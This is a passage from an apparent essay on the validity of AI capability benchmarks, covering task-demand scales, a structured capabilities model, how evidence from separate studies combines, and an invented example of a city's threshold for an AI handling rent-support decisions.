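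Claims about constructs such as reasoning remain the hardest to support. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that such constructs need the kind of network Cronbach and Meehl described, but concedes that building one is the main challenge. Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI research still lacks such a network. For now, a threshold that names an observable result is easier to defend than one that requires "reasoning".

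### Rating tasks by what they demand

Testing every system for every decision would be expensive, so it would help to predict success on new tasks from results on old ones. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this by rating tasks and AI systems on the same 18 scales. Eleven scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it requires. Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to "5 or more". A puzzle about another person's false belief might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

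The researchers used a language model to rate the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, and gave the questions to 15 models. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where its ability is 2, even though its average ability (2.25) is higher than the average demand (1.25).

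This is an advantage over a general factor, which depends on the other models in the sample. It also helps explain why researchers disagree about whether AI can reason. Microsoft's *ADeLe* paper reports that the same model can score above 90 per cent on an easy "reasoning" test and below 15 per cent on a harder one.

Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program on the demand ratings to predict whether a model would answer each question correctly. They evaluated it by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a question the model being tested gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The program averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds of questions, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the question text also scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of questions, and 0.79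 on new tasks.

On familiar benchmarks, the demand ratings therefore rank questions only slightly better than the language model does, if at all, though the gain is larger on new ones. The ratings' probabilities are more trustworthy even on familiar questions, where predicted and actual success rates differed by about one percentage point on average, compared with four for the language model.

Microsoft reports "approximately 88% accuracy" in predicting the performance of models such as GPT-4o. This figure may be the AUROC of 0.88 that the 2025 version of the study gives for GPT-4o, but AUROC is not the percentage of predictions that were right. An accuracy figure would also need a baseline. GPT-4o answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right 71 per cent of the time. The study has since appeared in *Nature*, on 1 April 2026 according to Cambridge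 Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

A regulator could use the scales to set a threshold as a level of demand and a required success rate, and keep it unchanged as new models arrive. The required rate would usually have to be much higher than the 50 per cent that defines an ability. The regulator would also need harder questions, because the best of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1, still succeeded fairly often at level 5, and today's models are far more capable. Few of the existing questions were about social understanding or physical space, and hardly any required a system to act over many steps.

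### Separating ability from size

Bigger models tend to do better on every test, which makes it hard to tell one ability from another. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns tries to solve this with a "structured capabilities model". He used the results of 4,395 language models on 19 sets of questions. Leaving out the details, his model is

ability = w × log(number of parameters) + the part that size doesn't explain

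adjusted test score = L × ability + measurement error.

Here w is how much an ability grows with size, and L is how much a test depends on that ability. Each of the five abilities has its own w. The adjustment allows for lucky guesses and for scores that level off near the top and bottom.

Ordinary factor analysis of the unadjusted scores found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the tests shared and rose with size. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns presents this as a benefit of combining the two approaches, but the adjusted scores gave almost the same split (41, 37 and 14 per cent) when he left size out, so the adjustment seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The model only partly separates size from ability, because all three large factors still rose with size.

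Its other results are mixed. With adjusted scores, including size made the overall fit slightly worse (an error of 0.068 instead of 0.062 on a common index). It improved two other measures, AIC and BIC, which reward a good fit but penalise complexity. Kearns also held out each set of questions in turn and predicted how the top fifth of models would do on it:

| Prediction method | Average squared error |
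|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Principal components of the other scores | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The difference between the first two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). The structured model won on 12 of the 19 sets, but chance alone would produce at least that many wins 18 per cent of the time. Most of its lead came from one set, on sequences of events. Without that set, the errors averaged 0.89 and 0.99. The idea is sensible, but this is not yet good evidence that it predicts better, and nobody should base a legal threshold on it.

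### When sound results don't join up

A decision usually relies on several studies, and we can make a mistake in combining them even if each is correct. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two well-supported conclusions may not support the conclusion we get by joining them. Suppose one study finds that a model gets 5 per cent of legal questions wrong, and another finds that lawyers catch 90 per cent of an AI tool's errors. If lawyers catch the new model's errors at the same rate, 0.5 per cent of its answers reach clients with an error. But the second study may have tested an older tool with more obvious errors. Lawyers might catch only 40 per cent of the new model's errors, in which case 3 per cent of answers would reach clients with one, six times as many.

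Reynolds would have evaluators check each link between two studies by asking whether both concern the same system, cases, conditions, outcome and period, and find further evidence wherever they differ. Companies that sell legal research tools skipped this step when they advertised that the tools' design prevented invented answers. Researchers later found such answers on more than 17 per cent of queries. Reynolds accepts that Kane's method already allowed for these checks. A separate procedure is still useful in AI, where the developer, the tester and the customer may each hold part of the evidence and nobody may have looked at all of it.

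Errors can also build up inside a single test. In many tests of AI agents, one program generates the tasks, another plays the user and a third judges the result. Caban imagines that these stages lose 30, 20 and 25 per cent of the "valid signal", which leaves

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42.

Caban calls this a heuristic, and it should be treated only as one. The remaining signal would be 70 per cent if every stage lost the same part, but only 25 per cent if each lost a different part. Caban also could not measure the loss from judging for any of the five benchmark set-ups examined.

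The individual failures Caban collects are more convincing than the formula. Agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of one set of airline-booking tasks. In another study, agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. A threshold of 80 per cent would mean little on a test with errors of that size.

### An illustration: rent support in one city

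The following example is invented. A city has to decide whether an AI system may approve or refuse routine applications for rent support without a caseworker checking each one. Knowing that the system "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" wouldn't settle this, because processing rent support might be one of the exceptions. The city could use this threshold instead:

> Caseworkers make serious errors on 4 per cent of routine applications to this office. The test gives 95 per cent confidence that the installed system's rate is lower.

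| Validity question | The city's answer | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Is the construct defined? | A serious error is a wrong refusal, or a payment wrong by more than $100 a month | Why $100, and which applications are routine |
| Do the tasks cover it? | Testers draw 1,000 routine applications at random from the past year | Whether rare but urgent cases should count for more |
| Do scores track outside outcomes? | In a six-month trial, caseworkers check every decision before it takes effect, and the city compares the errors they find with the test result | How close the two must be |
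| Are rival explanations excluded? | The developer has never seen the applications, and markers don't know whether a person or the system decided | Which remaining explanations are worth the cost of checking |
| Is the cut score justified, with its error stated? | The system passes with at most 29 serious errors | Whether matching caseworkers is good enough, and how much doubt to accept |
| Are interests and consequences examined? | An auditor chosen by neither the developer nor the office publishes the result, and applicants can appeal to a person | How to weigh a family's home against public money |

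The limit of 29 errors follows from the other choices. If the system's true error rate were exactly 4 per cent, it would make 29 or fewer errors in 1,000 cases only about 4 per cent of the time. Even a system with a true rate of 3 per cent would fail about half the time, though the city could reduce such failures by testing more applications.

The caseworkers' 4 per cent is also uncertain. If it came from an audit that found 20 serious errors in 500 files, their true rate could easily be between about 2.5 and 6 per cent. At 2.5 per cent, the city might replace its caseworkers with a system that makes more mistakes than they do. A better test would have caseworkers decide the same 1,000 applications as the system and compare the results directly. The markers' consistency also needs checking. Caban proposes that when scores decide whether a system is deployed, agreement between markers should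 be at least 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

An acceptable overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants wrote in a second language, and 15 of the 29 errors concerned them. Their error rate would be 15 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for everyone else, and the system would still pass. The testers can report this difference, but they can't decide whether the city should accept it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' call for wider participation is useful here, because tenants and managers may disagree about what makes an error serious.

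A second city could reuse the definitions and marking scheme, which would save much of the cost. It would still need to check that the result holds there, because its rules and applicants may differ. It could rate a sample of its own applications on Zhou and colleagues' scales to see where they are more demanding than the first city's, then test the system on those applications first.
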